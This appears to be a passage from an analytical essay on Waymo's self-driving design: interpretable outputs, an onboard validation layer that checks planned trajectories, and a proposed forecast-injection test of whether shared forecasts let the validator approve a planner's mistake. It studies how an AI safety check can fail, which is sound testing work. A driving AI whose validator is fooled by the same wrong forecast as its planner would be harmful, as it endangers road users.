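Waymo has argued for keeping some of a driving system's internal information in a form that engineers and software can check. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large network whose parts exchange learned vectors but which also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and the road layout. Waymo's uses for these outputs include validating the system's driving as it happens.

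Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects systems that go directly from raw pixels to steering commands, because their decisions are hard to understand. It describes a separate onboard validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that risk a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice president who wrote the post, also warned of the risks of single end-to-end systems in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo competes with the companies that use such systems, and neither article reports how often the validation layer prevents a mistake.

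Waymo doesn't describe testing whether a trajectory depends on a forecast, which is different from checking the trajectory. It also considers replayed recordings insufficient for testing, and the same objection applies to recovery tests in log replay.

Forecast edits could still test a validation layer. According to Waymo's 2025 post, one component predicts what other road users will do, generates the vehicle's trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If the validation layer used the same forecasts as the planner, one mistaken forecast could produce a dangerous trajectory and also make it look safe. Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't specify whether its forecasts are. A tester could insert the same wrong forecast wherever the system uses that component's forecasts, then separately record the planned trajectory and whether the layer accepts it. Otherwise, the layer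 could hide a planner's failure, as the backup system did in the CW-Net cyclist case.
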